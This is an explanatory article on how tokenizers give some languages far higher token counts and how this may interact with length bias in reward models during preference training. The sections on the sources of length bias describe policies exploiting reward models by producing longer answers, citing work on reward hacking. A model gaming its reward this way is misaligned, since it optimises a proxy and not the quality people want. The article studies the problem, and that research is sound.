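# Tokenization differences across languages and length bias in reward models

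## What tokens, reward models and preference training are

Large language models read and write text as tokens, which are often words or parts of words. A tokenizer, the fixed procedure that splits text into tokens, produces more tokens for the same content in some languages than in others. Suppose a chatbot's answer about how to renew a passport takes 200 tokens in English. A faithful translation into another language might take 600. That language then has a token premium of 3, meaning it uses three tokens for every English token.

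Token premiums raise the cost of using a model and may also affect how it learns. Developers train language models on preferences. People or other models compare responses, and training makes the favoured kind more likely. In many systems, a second model, called a reward model, learns from these comparisons and gives each new response a numerical score. Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) reported in *A Long Way to Go* that these scores can rise with the length of the response. A reward model has a length bias if length changes the score while quality stays the same.

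The two effects may combine. The 400 extra tokens in the example add no content, but if they still change the score, preference training could push some languages towards longer answers, or give a weaker or distorted signal about which answers in those languages are good. The effect may be smaller than this suggests, because a reward model usually compares two responses to the same prompt, mostly in the same language, and the effect of extra tokens in both may at least partly cancel out. Much depends on where in the training process token counts have any influence.

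### Tokens and byte-pair encoding

A tokenizer consists of a vocabulary, which lists every token the model can use, and a rule for cutting any text into items from that list. Developers normally settle both before training the language model. The most common way to build a vocabulary is byte-pair encoding, which began in 1994 as a method for compressing data. *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units* (Sennrich, Haddow and Birch, 2015) adapted it to language because translation systems of the time had vocabularies of 30,000 to 50,000 words and could not produce a word outside them.

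The algorithm starts with single characters, plus a marker for the end of a word. It counts how often each pair of neighbouring symbols occurs in a body of training text, joins the most frequent pair into a new symbol and adds that symbol to the vocabulary. Then it counts again with the new symbol in place. Each round adds one entry, and the developer only has to choose the number of rounds.

Sennrich and colleagues include a toy example in code, using a text that contains "low" five times, "lower" twice, "newest" six times and "widest" three times. The letters "e" and "s" appear next to each other nine times, and no adjacent pair is more common, so they merge first. "Es" then merges with "t", and "est" with the end-of-word marker. After the ten merges in the code, "newest" and "low" are each a single token. "Widest" still takes three tokens (wi, d, est), and "lower" takes four (low, e, r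 and the end-of-word marker). "Newest" and "widest" both have six letters, but "newest" takes fewer tokens only because it is more common in the training text.

A finished tokenizer breaks a new text into the smallest units and applies the recorded merges in their original order, without counting anything again. The same text therefore always yields the same tokens. *Parity-Aware Byte-Pair Encoding* (Foroutan, Meister and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the procedure with the string "babab" and two merges, b with a and then ba with b. The first merge gives ba, ba, b and the second gives ba, bab, so five units become two.

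Many current tokenizers start from bytes instead of characters. Computers store text as bytes, numbers from 0 to 255, and every character in every script corresponds to one or more of them. A starting vocabulary of 256 symbols can therefore represent any text, but the encoding may be long. If most of the training text is English, most merges go to pairs that are common in English, while a language with little text gets few merges of its own and its tokens stay closer to single bytes. Foroutan and colleagues trace the longer token sequences of such languages to the rule of merging the most frequent pairs, although scripts and grammar also matter.

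A token count therefore depends on both the text and the tokenizer, even within English. In *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024) used a set of summaries of Reddit posts. The maximum summary length was 48 tokens with the tokenizer of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, and 53 with the tokenizer of Pythia, the family of open models they trained.

### Reward models

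Reward models are trained on preference pairs. Each pair has a prompt and two responses, one labelled preferred and the other rejected. The judges may be people or language models. People sometimes rank several responses at once, and a ranking of four yields six pairs, while a ranking of nine yields 36. For the open model family Tülu 3, Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) had OpenAI's GPT-4o rate four responses to each prompt from 1 to 5 on helpfulness, instruction-following, honesty and truthfulness. The response with the highest average became the preferred one, and they drew the rejected one at random from those with a lower average.

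To build the reward model itself, developers usually take an existing language model and add a small output layer that produces one number instead of a prediction of the next token. The Bradley-Terry formula, an older statistical model of paired contests, connects that number to the labels. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two responses to the same prompt, then

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

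Equal scores give a probability of one half, a lead of 1 gives about 0.73, and a lead of 2 gives about 0.88. Training adjusts the model's weights to make the observed labels as probable as possible, which means minimising the average of −log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected)). A pair with equal scores contributes 0.69 to this loss. The contribution falls to 0.13 if the preferred response leads by 2 and rises to 2.13 if it trails by 2.

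The formula uses only the difference between scores, so adding the same constant to every score leaves all the probabilities unchanged, as Lambert (2025) points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Suppose a reward model scored everything in Swahili five points too low. The error would cancel in a comparison between two Swahili responses and would not affect the training loss, but it could decide a comparison between a Swahili response and an English one. Good performance on same-language comparisons is therefore no evidence about performance on mixed-language ones.

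The output layer can produce a number at every token, but the standard design takes the score only from the last token, typically a special one that marks the end of the response. In an example from Huang and colleagues, the numbers shown for the words of a short summary range from −7.04 to 0.24, and the end marker has 0.65, which is the summary's score. The other numbers have no valid meaning because training never compared them with anything. An ordinary reward model therefore does not add up points token by token, so a longer response has no automatic advantage or handicap.

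Another design, the outcome reward model, is common for mathematics. It estimates at every token how likely the response is to end in a correct answer, and developers then combine these estimates into one score. Depending on how they do this, the score can vary with the number of tokens. Lambert lists the mean, the minimum and the product among the options. With a steady estimate of 0.99 per token, the mean is 0.99 at any length, while the product is about 0.13 over 200 tokens and 0.002 over 600. Process reward models score each step of a chain of reasoning. Some developers use no scoring layer and instead prompt a language model to act as judge.

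### How preferences train a policy

The policy is the language model being trained. Training usually aims for a high score from the reward model while keeping the policy close to a reference model, which is a frozen copy of the policy from before this stage. Without the reference model, the policy could drift towards odd text that happens to score well. Training maximises the average of r(x, y) − β · KL, where x is the prompt, y is the response and r(x, y) is the reward model's score. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of the reference model, and β sets how strongly training penalises that movement.

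Proximal policy optimization (PPO) is the classic algorithm for this. The policy generates a response, and the reward model scores it. PPO treats each token as a separate action. According to *Back to Basics* (2024), the score is given only at the end marker, and every other token receives only its own part of the KL penalty. Another network, the value model, estimates at each token how much reward is still to come. The token's advantage is the reward that followed minus this estimate. PPO makes tokens with a positive advantage more likely in that context and those with a negative advantage less likely. It also limits the size of each step. In Huang and colleagues' setup, once a token's probability has risen by more than 20 per cent in a round of updates, a positive advantage no longer raises it.

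Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) drops the value model. The policy generates several responses to one prompt, and the algorithm computes each response's advantage by subtracting the group's mean score from its score and dividing by the group's standard deviation. Scores of 1, 2, 3 and 6 have a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of about 1.87, so the four advantages are −1.07, −0.53, 0 and 1.60. Every token in a response receives the same advantage. Subtracting the mean cancels any constant shared by all the scores, as the difference in the Bradley-Terry formula does. A constant penalty on one language therefore disappears from the advantages if all the responses in the group are in that language, but not if the policy sometimes answers in English instead.

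Direct methods skip both the separate reward model and the generation of new responses. The best known is direct preference optimization (DPO). Under the objective above, each reward has one best policy, and a policy and its reference model together imply a reward, up to a term that depends only on the prompt. DPO computes this implicit reward by subtracting the reference model's log-probability for a response from the policy's and multiplying the difference by β. It then puts the implicit rewards of the preferred and rejected responses into the Bradley-Terry formula and trains the policy on the pairs directly. The prompt-only term cancels because both responses share the prompt.

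DPO's loss resembles that of reward modelling, but DPO computes its score from a language model's probability for the response. This probability is the product of the probabilities of the individual tokens, so the log-probability is a sum with one term per token. Huang and colleagues note that ordinary reward modelling applies its loss only at the end marker, whereas DPO applies it to all the tokens. Some variants, including the length-normalized DPO that Lambert and colleagues adopted for Tülu 3, divide the sum by the number of tokens.

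### Where a token count can enter

In an ordinary reward model, length can affect the score only through what the network has learned. The internal state at the last token depends on all the tokens before it, so it can carry information about length. If longer responses won more often in the preference data, the network may have learned to associate length with higher scores. It is much less clear which measure of length it would have learned to use. In English text, the numbers of tokens, words and paragraphs rise together with the amount of information, but translating a text can change its token and word counts while the information stays the same. If the relevant measure is tokens, the count comes from the reward model's own tokenizer, which may differ from the policy's.

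The implicit reward sums one term per token, so the passport answer contributes 200 terms in English and 600 in translation. If training changed the log-probability of every token by the same amount, the total for the translation would change three times as much. The amounts need not be equal, however, because the later pieces of a split word are often easy to predict from the first.

Developers also state some training rules in tokens, and these apply whatever the judges preferred. Most systems cap the length of a response to save computation. A cap of 400 tokens leaves the English answer whole but cuts off the last third of the translation. Training can also penalize the truncated response. Huang and colleagues assign a fixed score of −1 to a response without an end marker, and *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) gives −10 as an example of a large negative reward for truncation. The KL penalty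 accumulates token by token, and *On the Emergence of Thinking in LLMs I* (2025) observes that it lowers the total reward of longer responses. Standard GRPO averages over the tokens of each response before it averages over responses, so at equal advantage a token in a 600-token response has a third of the weight of a token in a 200-token one.

These routes have to be studied and fixed separately. Only experiments can show whether a reward model has learned to favour certain token counts, and in which languages. The formula for the implicit reward shows that the number of terms grows with the token count, but not how this affects the policy. Simple arithmetic gives the effect of a cap on a given response, but not on a whole training run. Dividing the implicit reward by the token count does not change a separate reward model, and removing length bias from a reward model does not stop a cap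 from cutting off a translation at token 400.

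## Why the same text takes more tokens in some languages

The premium of 3 in the passport example was illustrative. *The Invisible Language Tax* (Serval, 2026) reports measured premiums for the tokenizers of widely used 2026 models, including 0.95 for Chinese with DeepSeek's tokenizer and 14.32 for Khmer with Mistral's. Such differences have three main causes. Some scripts take more bytes per character, tokenizers have fewer merges for languages that were rare in their training text, and some languages need more characters or words to express the same content. A better vocabulary can supply missing merges, but it can't reduce the number of characters or words in the text.

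### Measures of length

The token premium compares two versions of one text:

token premium = tokens in language A / tokens in English, with the same tokenizer

Fertility is the number of tokens divided by the number of words, so it requires text in only one language. Compression rate usually means bytes of text per token, but *Explaining and Mitigating Crosslingual Tokenizer Inequities* (Arnett, Chang and colleagues, 2025) measures compression as the total number of tokens a tokenizer needs for a fixed set of translated sentences. Dividing a language's total by the English total gives the token premium. The byte premium is the same ratio with bytes instead of tokens.

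The English sentence "I drink water." has 14 characters, and its Greek translation, "Πίνω νερό.", has only 10. Computers normally store text in UTF-8, which uses one byte for a basic Latin letter, a space or a full stop, and two bytes for a Greek letter. The English sentence therefore takes 14 bytes, while the Greek one takes 18 because eight of its characters are Greek letters. The simplest possible tokenizer turns every byte into a token, which gives the Greek sentence a token premium of 18/14, or 1.29.

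Fertility makes the gap look larger. English has 14 tokens for three words, or 4.67 per word, while Greek has 18 tokens for two words, or 9 per word. The ratio is 1.93. Greek needs fewer words here because the ending of the verb already expresses "I", and fertility ignores this saving. Bytes per token, by contrast, is exactly 1 in both languages and shows no gap at all. A simple identity links fertility to the premium:

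token premium = (fertility in A / fertility in English) × (words in A / words in English)

For the Greek sentence this gives 1.93 × 2/3 = 1.29. Fertility works well for comparing two tokenizers on the same text, but across languages it depends on both the tokenizer and how much meaning a word carries. Arnett and colleagues (2025) avoid it for this reason. They point out that Chinese has no spaces between words, and that a single word of Eastern Canadian Inuktitut can mean "They wanted to catch a walrus".

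### Bytes per character

Arnett, Chang and Bergen (2024), in *A Bit of a Problem*, split the byte premium into two factors:

byte premium = (bytes per character in A / bytes per character in English) × (characters in A / characters in English)

The Greek sentence averages 1.8 bytes per character and has 10 characters, while the English has 14, and 1.8 × 10/14 is again 1.29. Bytes per character and character count often have opposite effects. Chinese characters take more bytes than Latin letters, but a Chinese text needs far fewer of them. Burmese and Georgian characters also take more bytes, without a similar drop in character count to offset them. Arnett and colleagues (2024) used large collections of translated sentences to estimate byte premiums of 5.10 for Burmese and 4.34 for Georgian.

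Some language models read raw bytes and have no learned merges. Ovcharov (2026), in *The Tokenizer Tax Across 24 European Languages*, writes that such models eliminate the disparity between languages. The arithmetic contradicts this, because a model with one token per byte has a token premium equal to the byte premium. For ByT5, a model of this kind, Arnett and colleagues (2025) cite premiums of 3.51 for Burmese and 3.94 for Shan, another language of Myanmar. Byte-level input does treat all languages by the same rule, but the rule starts from an encoding that was already uneven. (The two figures for Burmese, 5.10 and 3.51, come from different sets of translations and show how much these estimates can vary.)

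Many of the extra bytes are redundant because neighbouring letters of the same script often begin with the same byte. When Arnett and colleagues (2024) compressed the texts with gzip, a common compression program, a byte premium of 4.0 shrank to roughly 1.7. Byte-pair encoding can reduce this redundancy in a similar way, but only for languages that get enough merges.

### Missing merges

The Ukrainian word for "responsibility" has 16 letters and takes up 32 bytes. Ovcharov ran it through six tokenizers. The Gemma 2 and Llama 3.3 tokenizers each split it into four tokens, most of them recognisable parts of the word. DeepSeek V3's tokenizer produced eight and Qwen3's nine, several of them single letters. Llama 3.3 and DeepSeek V3 both have vocabularies of about 128,000 entries, and Qwen3 has about 151,000. Vocabulary size therefore cannot explain the difference, which Ovcharov attributes to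 how many entries each vocabulary has for Cyrillic text.

To isolate the effect of training text, Serval trained tokenizers with the same algorithm and a vocabulary of 50,000 entries, each on 48 million bytes of European Parliament proceedings, and varied only the proportions of French and English. With no French in the training text, French had a premium of about 1.8. With 25 per cent French, the premium was 1.17. Increasing the share to 75 per cent cut the French token count by only another 2.3 per cent and raised the English count by 3.8 per cent. A modest share of French therefore gave most of the benefit, at least for two related languages in one script.

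The test also showed that the premium, being a ratio to the English token count, can fall even when the other language needs no fewer tokens. With enough French in the mix, the premium fell to about 0.75, largely because English took more tokens. *Inherited Weights* (Câmara, 2026) reports that the tokenizer of Tucano, a Brazilian model built for Portuguese, gave lower premiums than six widely used tokenizers for 11 of 13 Global South languages in Latin script, including Guarani. It concludes that the Portuguese vocabulary encodes these languages in fewer tokens. However, Tucano's tokenizer probably also splits English more finely than the others do, which alone would lower every premium. The raw token counts are needed to determine whether these languages actually take fewer tokens.

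Outside such experiments, the evidence on training text is indirect, because companies seldom publish what they trained their tokenizers on. In Ovcharov's measurements, Ukrainian averages 2.66 tokens per word, against 2.25 for Polish and 2.33 for Bulgarian, which also uses Cyrillic. Ukrainian and Polish have similar numbers of speakers and comparably rich grammar, but OSCAR, a public collection of web text that can only stand in for the actual training text, contains 3.2 billion Ukrainian words and 18.1 billion Polish ones.

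### Longer wording

The same content can also take more text in one language than in another. Serval measured this effect separately from the tokenizer's contribution to the French premium. The French versions of 1,997 English news sentences had 18 per cent more characters than the originals. Tekken, Mistral's tokenizer, used 11 per cent more tokens per character in French than in English, and Llama 3's used 33 per cent more. Multiplying the two factors gives premiums of 1.31 for Tekken and 1.58 for Llama 3. Even if a tokenizer handled French characters as efficiently as English ones, the premium on these texts would be 1.18. Serval warns against applying the 18 per cent figure to French in general, because all the French sentences were translations from English and translators may add words.

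Token counts also depend on how a language divides text into words. Most tokenizers split text at spaces before applying any merges, so no token can cover two words. A language that spreads its content over many short words needs at least one token for each, however good the tokenizer's vocabulary is. Arnett and colleagues (2025) give one news sentence in three languages, and it has 43 space-separated words in English, 44 in Scottish Gaelic and 28 in Finnish. Many Gaelic words have only one to three letters, so merging those letters saves few tokens.

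The same study found that some of the premium remains even when every language gets equal treatment. The researchers trained about 7,000 tokenizers, each on a single language, for 97 languages in all. They gave every language 300 megabytes of text and compared vocabularies of equal size. No language had to compete with English for merges, yet the number of tokens for the same translated sentences still varied widely. Larger vocabularies lowered the counts but did not significantly narrow the spread. The content of the training text also explained little of the variation. For seven languages with very high counts, training on translations of the material used for English changed the totals by only about 1 per cent.

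The order of the languages changed, however. Languages in Latin script needed more tokens on average than those in Cyrillic, and languages with higher byte premiums tended to need slightly fewer tokens. This suggests that the heavy premiums of non-Latin scripts in multilingual tokenizers come mostly from a shortage of merges, which leaves the extra bytes uncombined. When a language has its own vocabulary, merges combine most of the bytes, and the wording matters more. Even so, the share of spaces in the text explained only 16 per cent of the variation between languages at one typical vocabulary size. Adding the overlap between training and test text and the average token length raised this to 30 per cent, and the rest has no accepted explanation.

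### Premiums in current tokenizers

Researchers first documented these gaps on a large scale in 2023. *Language Model Tokenizers Introduce Unfairness Between Languages* (Petrov, La Malfa and colleagues, 2023) found that token counts for the same text could differ by a factor of up to 15 between languages. *Do All Languages Cost the Same?* (Ahia, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) examined how this affects customers of commercial models, who pay by the token. Many tokenizers have changed since then, which has changed these numbers.

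Serval's September 2026 comparison, the broadest recent one, covers 124 translations of the same English news. The median premium is between 1.69 and 2.15, depending on the tokenizer. The table shows four of the languages.

| Tokenizer | French | Chinese (simplified) | Hindi | Khmer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o200k | 1.36 | 1.26 | 1.61 | 3.24 |
| Meta Llama 3 | 1.58 | 1.31 | 2.63 | 8.50 |
| Alibaba Qwen3 | 1.56 | 1.03 | 4.56 | 6.27 |
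| DeepSeek V3/V4 | 1.55 | 0.95 | 2.90 | 6.46 |
| Google Gemma 3 | 1.41 | 1.09 | 1.34 | 2.43 |
| Mistral Tekken | 1.31 | 1.40 | 1.84 | 14.32 |

The Khmer premium varies almost sixfold between tokenizers, while the French premium varies little. An English answer of 200 tokens would take about 1,700 tokens in Khmer with Llama 3's tokenizer and about 490 with Gemma 3's. A policy and a reward model from different families could therefore have very different token counts for the same answer.

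Tokenizers also differ in how many tokens they use for the same English text. Serval measured a mid-range French premium of 1.45 for the tokenizer of Anthropic's fifth generation of Claude models. But this tokenizer uses about 84,000 tokens for the English news, while the others use 52,000 to 54,000. The premium doesn't measure this difference because it is relative to each tokenizer's own English count. With this tokenizer, a limit stated in tokens, such as a cap on response length, would be reached after less text in every language.

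Câmara compared seven tokenizers from 2023 and 2024 on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in 31 languages and found large but uneven progress. Bengali's premium fell from 6.9 with Pythia's tokenizer from 2023 to 1.69 with OpenAI's o200k from 2024, while Amharic's fell only from 10.0 to 6.8. These values are less precise than they look, because the declaration is short and written in legal language. Arnett and colleagues (2024) computed byte premiums from several texts and found that those from the declaration had a correlation of only 0.59 with those from their largest collection, compared with 0.92 for premiums from the Bible.

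The premium measured for a language can differ between texts. For Yoruba with the o200k tokenizer, Câmara reports 3.14, while *Measuring the Tokenization Premium* (Roy, Roy and Patel, 2026) reports 2.37 on 120 short texts about Python programming, in which the names of errors and commands stayed in English. The Yoruba texts in the second study were machine translations with only a light check, so the exact value is uncertain. Both studies found a much higher premium for Yoruba than for Bengali, although Yoruba uses the Latin alphabet. One likely reason is that Yoruba has many accents and dots below letters, and vocabularies built mainly from English contain few letters with these marks.

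The differences are smaller within Europe. Ovcharov measured fertility (tokens per word) on translated sentences in 25 languages, using the tokenizers of Llama 4 Maverick, Llama 3.3, Gemma 2, GPT-4o, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen3. English averaged 1.23, Spanish 1.46, German 1.76, Finnish 2.99 and Greek 3.09. Greek ranged from 2.29 with Llama 4 Maverick to 5.73 with Qwen3.

Ovcharov treats the ratio of two languages' fertilities as the ratio of costs for the same content, which overstates the gap for languages with long words. Finnish has 2.4 times the fertility of English, but if Finnish texts generally had 28 words for every 43 in English, as in the sentence above, the identity would give a token premium of about 1.6. One sentence is weak evidence for the exact figure, but the premium is clearly below 2.4.

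### Fertility and accuracy

Longer token sequences might also make a model worse at the language. *The Token Tax* (Lundin, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested this with AfriMMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 16 African languages that covers five subjects, from elementary mathematics to international law. The researchers fitted a straight line to accuracy as a function of fertility for each of ten models on each subject, 50 regressions in all.

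The slope was negative in all 50 regressions, so languages with more tokens per word tended to have lower accuracy. Twenty-four of the slopes were statistically significant at the 5 per cent level. Among 50 tests some will look significant by chance, so the researchers applied the Benjamini-Hochberg correction, which limits the expected share of false positives among the significant results. Twelve regressions remained significant, none of them on global facts. In those twelve, each additional token per word was associated with a drop in accuracy of 8 to 18.5 percentage points. In 14 of the 50 regressions, tokens per word explained less than a tenth of the variation in accuracy.

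All fifty slopes are negative, but this is weaker evidence than fifty independent results would be. The regressions use the same languages, and the models were probably trained on much of the same web text. A few languages with high fertility and low accuracy could make every slope negative.

A more serious problem is that a shortage of training text can cause both high fertility and low accuracy. A language with few merges is usually also rare in the text used to train the model, which then learns less of its vocabulary and grammar and gets more questions wrong. The slope of accuracy against fertility would therefore be negative even if splitting words did no harm. Lundin and colleagues acknowledge this and claim only a correlation. Fertility also depends on grammar, since languages that can express a whole clause in one verb have more tokens per word with almost any tokenizer.

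DeepSeek R1 and DeepSeek V3 come from the same base model and share its tokenizer, but their accuracy differs in the data. R1, which has additional training in reasoning, averaged 67.1 per cent on the African languages, while V3 averaged 54.0 per cent. In microeconomics, the slope was −0.157 for V3, one of the twelve that survived, and −0.088 for R1, which was not significant. More tokens per word may still hurt both models, but the size of the slope depends on more than the tokenizer.

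Comparing models within one language avoids the differences between languages but introduces differences between models. Ovcharov compared seven models on a test of Ukrainian grammar. Models with lower fertility tended to score higher (rank correlation −0.43), but with only seven models this could easily be chance (p = 0.34).

The cleanest way to test whether token counts affect accuracy is to change the tokenizer and keep the model's training text the same. Foroutan and colleagues did this by comparing ordinary byte-pair encoding with a version designed to even out token counts across languages. In nearly all of the 22 languages they tested, the difference in accuracy was within the standard error. They present this as evidence that evening out token counts does no harm, but it also gives no sign that doing so improves accuracy, and a small effect could have gone undetected.

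A reward model's poor result in a language with a high token premium is therefore weak evidence of a length problem. If the model ranks Amharic answers badly, the cause may be the number of tokens, the shortage of Amharic text in its training, or both, and a correlation with fertility cannot distinguish these causes.

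## Length bias in reward models

A token premium can affect a reward model's scores only if those scores depend on length. In English they often do, but the direction of the effect differs between models. Several recent reward models penalise long answers, while an older one favours them.

### Bias, correlation and justified preference

Length bias is the effect of a response's length on its reward score when quality is held fixed. *BiasReducer* (2026) notes that this bias can favour longer or shorter responses. But longer responses can also score higher because they are better. For example, an answer about renewing a passport that lists the necessary documents is longer than one that omits them, and a good reward model should score it higher.

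A simple model separates the two effects. Suppose

score = quality + b × length

Here b is the bias, the slope of score against length at fixed quality. If quality rises on average by c for each added unit of length in some collection of responses, a plot of score against length has a slope of b + c. If c is 0.3 per 100 words and b is −0.1, scores rise by 0.2 per 100 words even though the reward model penalises length. A positive correlation between score and length is therefore compatible with a bias in either direction, or with none.

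In *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, Hu, Song and colleagues (2024) tried to separate the effects by having GPT-4 judge variants of its own answers to general instructions. Detailed answers beat the originals, and the originals beat concise ones. When the researchers pasted an answer three times in a row, which tripled its length without adding information, it won less than half of its comparisons with the original. GPT-4 therefore did not reward length alone. But repetition is an obvious fault, so a judge with a moderate bias towards length might still mark it down.

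Hu and colleagues conclude that length matters mainly because longer answers contain more information. They measure information by conditional entropy, which is roughly how unpredictable the text is given the prompt, and some padding may count as information by this measure.

In some tasks the preference for length is largely justified. *Long-form RewardBench* (2026) tests reward models on long pieces of writing, and its rejected responses are short more often than its preferred ones. It attributes this to the value of detail in such tasks. The rejected responses also came mostly from smaller models, so some of the difference in length may arise because the weaker writing happened to be shorter.

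The phrase "at fixed quality" is harder to apply than it looks. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) calls a feature spurious if the true reward does not depend on it, on average, once the prompt and the other listed features are fixed. Whether length is spurious therefore depends on which features researchers list and which responses they average over. It could be spurious for arithmetic but relevant for essays. The paper adds that preference data alone may not distinguish a spurious feature from one that matters, because many reward functions can explain the same choices. Better evidence comes from experiments that deliberately vary a response's length while keeping everything else as constant as possible.

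### Where the bias comes from

One source of length bias is the preference data. Singhal and colleagues examined three English datasets. WebGPT has long answers to open questions, which people compared in pairs. Stack has technical answers from the Stack Exchange websites, with preferences based on upvotes. RLCD has dialogues in which a language model wrote both responses and was instructed to make the rejected one, for example, unhelpful. Always picking the longer response would match the preference label in 55.7 per cent of pairs in WebGPT, 59.6 per cent in Stack and 63.1 per cent in RLCD.

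Some preference data has little length skew. In the data that *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) analyses, preferred responses average 956 characters and rejected ones 940, a difference of less than 2 per cent.

Annotators' habits are a likely second source. *Loose lips sink ships* (Shen, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) suggests that annotators lean towards longer text. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) points out that length tends to accompany comprehensiveness, so a reward model can learn length as a stand-in for it. Annotators' habits cannot explain all of the skew, because it is largest in RLCD, where nobody compared the responses. The skew there may arise because a model told to be unhelpful writes less.

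A skew of this size gives length only a small advantage in any single comparison. A reward model whose only input was which response was longer would minimize its Bradley-Terry loss by scoring the longer response higher by the log odds, which is ln(0.557/0.443) = 0.23 for WebGPT and ln(0.631/0.369) = 0.54 for RLCD. But a policy can gain this advantage on almost every prompt, because nearly any answer can be made longer. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, argue more generally that superficial features are easier to produce than better reasoning, so training shifts the policy towards them.

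Length is also easy for reward models to learn. Singhal and colleagues tracked how much higher a reward model scored the preferred response than the rejected one in each preference pair during training. For most pairs the difference stayed close to zero, which means the model learned little from them. When the model ranked a pair confidently, it usually favored the longer response, whether or not that was the preferred one.

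If the skew in the data were the only cause, removing it should remove the correlation. Singhal and colleagues discarded pairs until longer and shorter responses were preferred equally often at each difference in length. On WebGPT, the correlation between score and length among responses to the same prompt fell from 0.72 to −0.13. The reward model's accuracy also fell, from 61.5 to 52.6 per cent, which is barely better than guessing, so it had apparently learned very little apart from length. On RLCD, the correlation only fell from 0.67 to 0.62, and accuracy was still 73.1 per cent. The RLCD model may have relied on features that accompany length, such as the amount of helpful content, but the experiment cannot confirm this.

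### The experiments of 2023

Shen and colleagues plotted the scores of 4,000 responses against the logarithm of their length. They used a reward model trained on a standard set of human preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness, and its scores rose clearly with length. The plot became a common illustration of length bias, but by itself it shows only the combined slope, b + c. It also pools responses to different prompts. Responses to prompts that call for longer answers may score higher for other reasons, and these differences between prompts have no effect when a policy's responses to a single prompt are compared.

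Singhal and colleagues also trained policies by applying PPO to 7-billion-parameter Llama models that had already been trained to follow instructions. They used a separate reward model for each of three datasets, and responses became longer in all three cases. To find out how much of the increase in reward came from length, they grouped responses by length in 20-token ranges and compared scores before and after training within each group, where an improvement could not come from a large change in length.

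They then replaced the reward model with a formula that ignores content:

reward = 1 − |length / L − 1|

The reward depends on how close a response is to L, a target length in tokens. With the WebGPT target of 156, a response of 156 tokens receives a reward of 1, and responses of 78 or 234 tokens receive 0.5. For comparison, the researchers also sampled eight responses from the untrained policy and kept the longest. Simulated annotators, built from OpenAI models, compared the results with ordinary responses from the untrained policy, so a win rate of 50 per cent means no improvement.

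| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean tokens before PPO | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Mean tokens after PPO | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Share of reward gain at similar length | 2.0% | 53.4% | 27.2% |
| Win rate, learned reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate, length-only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |
| Win rate, longest of eight | 48% | 57% | 52% |

On WebGPT, almost all of the gain in reward came from longer responses. The exact share is uncertain because few responses from before and after training had similar lengths. With a stronger KL penalty, which kept responses shorter, 15.1 per cent of the gain remained when comparing responses of similar length. This figure was higher for Stack, perhaps partly because its responses were already close to the maximum length and could not grow much.

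The length-only reward reproduced most of the improvement in win rate, and on two datasets it did slightly better than the learned reward. One possible explanation, which Singhal and colleagues acknowledge, is that the simulated annotators also favoured length. The last row of the table makes this less convincing as the whole explanation. On WebGPT, the longest of eight responses averaged 141 tokens and won 48 per cent of comparisons, while the policy with the length-only reward averaged 118 tokens and won 56 per cent.

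Training with the formula must therefore have changed more than length. When the researchers removed the KL penalty, responses grew to 167 tokens on WebGPT and 163 on RLCD, but the win rates fell to 53 and 51 per cent. They suspect that the penalty discourages repetitive padding, so the policy has to reach the target length by writing more descriptive answers. If so, some of the gain reflected a justified preference for fuller answers. The experiment is strong evidence that the learned rewards added little beyond length, but weaker evidence that the added length was worthless.

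### Reward models since 2023

Later studies changed length directly. Bharadwaj and colleagues took 100 English questions from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots, and had a language model rewrite a response to each in a more verbose style. The model then rewrote the verbose version in a plainer style, so that both of the compared versions had been rewritten. Reward models and model judges favoured the verbose version 60.1 per cent of the time, and their choices often differed from the majority of three human votes.

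However, the rewriting did not always hold quality fixed. In one of their examples, the base response states that exercise improves cardiovascular health, strengthens muscles and reduces stress. The verbose version also mentions jogging or cycling for at least 30 minutes a day, resistance training and lower cortisol, so a reader could reasonably prefer it for the extra facts.

Mathematics offers a firmer standard, because the length of an explanation doesn't change whether the answer is correct. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) used GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems. For each problem, a small Llama model wrote a correct answer (171 words on average), a wrong answer (184) and a longer version of the correct answer (477). The researchers then counted how often each of five reward models scored the correct answer higher than the wrong one.

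Both comparisons used the same wrong answer, and only the length of the correct answer changed, so a reward model without length bias should be equally accurate in both. The table also gives two correlations between score and length on other datasets. The first pools all prompts from RewardBench 2, a general test of reward models. The second is calculated across 64 responses to each prompt from AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions, and then averaged over the prompts.

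| Reward model | Accuracy, concise correct answer | Accuracy, verbose correct answer | Correlation, RewardBench 2 | Correlation within prompts, AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | 0.61 | 0.17 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 0.47 | 0.09 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 0.30 | 0.07 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 0.27 | 0.13 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 0.37 | −0.06 |

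DeBERTa, a reward model from 2023, could not distinguish correct answers from wrong ones of similar length. Its accuracy was 83.7 per cent when the correct answers were verbose, but this is almost no evidence of mathematical ability, because the model gave higher scores to longer text. It would probably have chosen the wrong answers just as often if they had been the verbose ones, although Fein and colleagues did not include that comparison.

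The four newer models have the opposite bias. Skywork-Qwen-8B chose the correct answer in 84.9 per cent of cases when it was concise and in 71.0 per cent when it was verbose. AllenAI-Llama-8B's accuracy fell by 25 percentage points. A low score for padding is defensible when both answers are correct, since a reader gains little from 477 words about a school problem, but much harder to defend when it puts a wrong answer ahead of a right one. The small model that expanded the answers may also have introduced mistakes or confusing steps, which could explain some of the drop.

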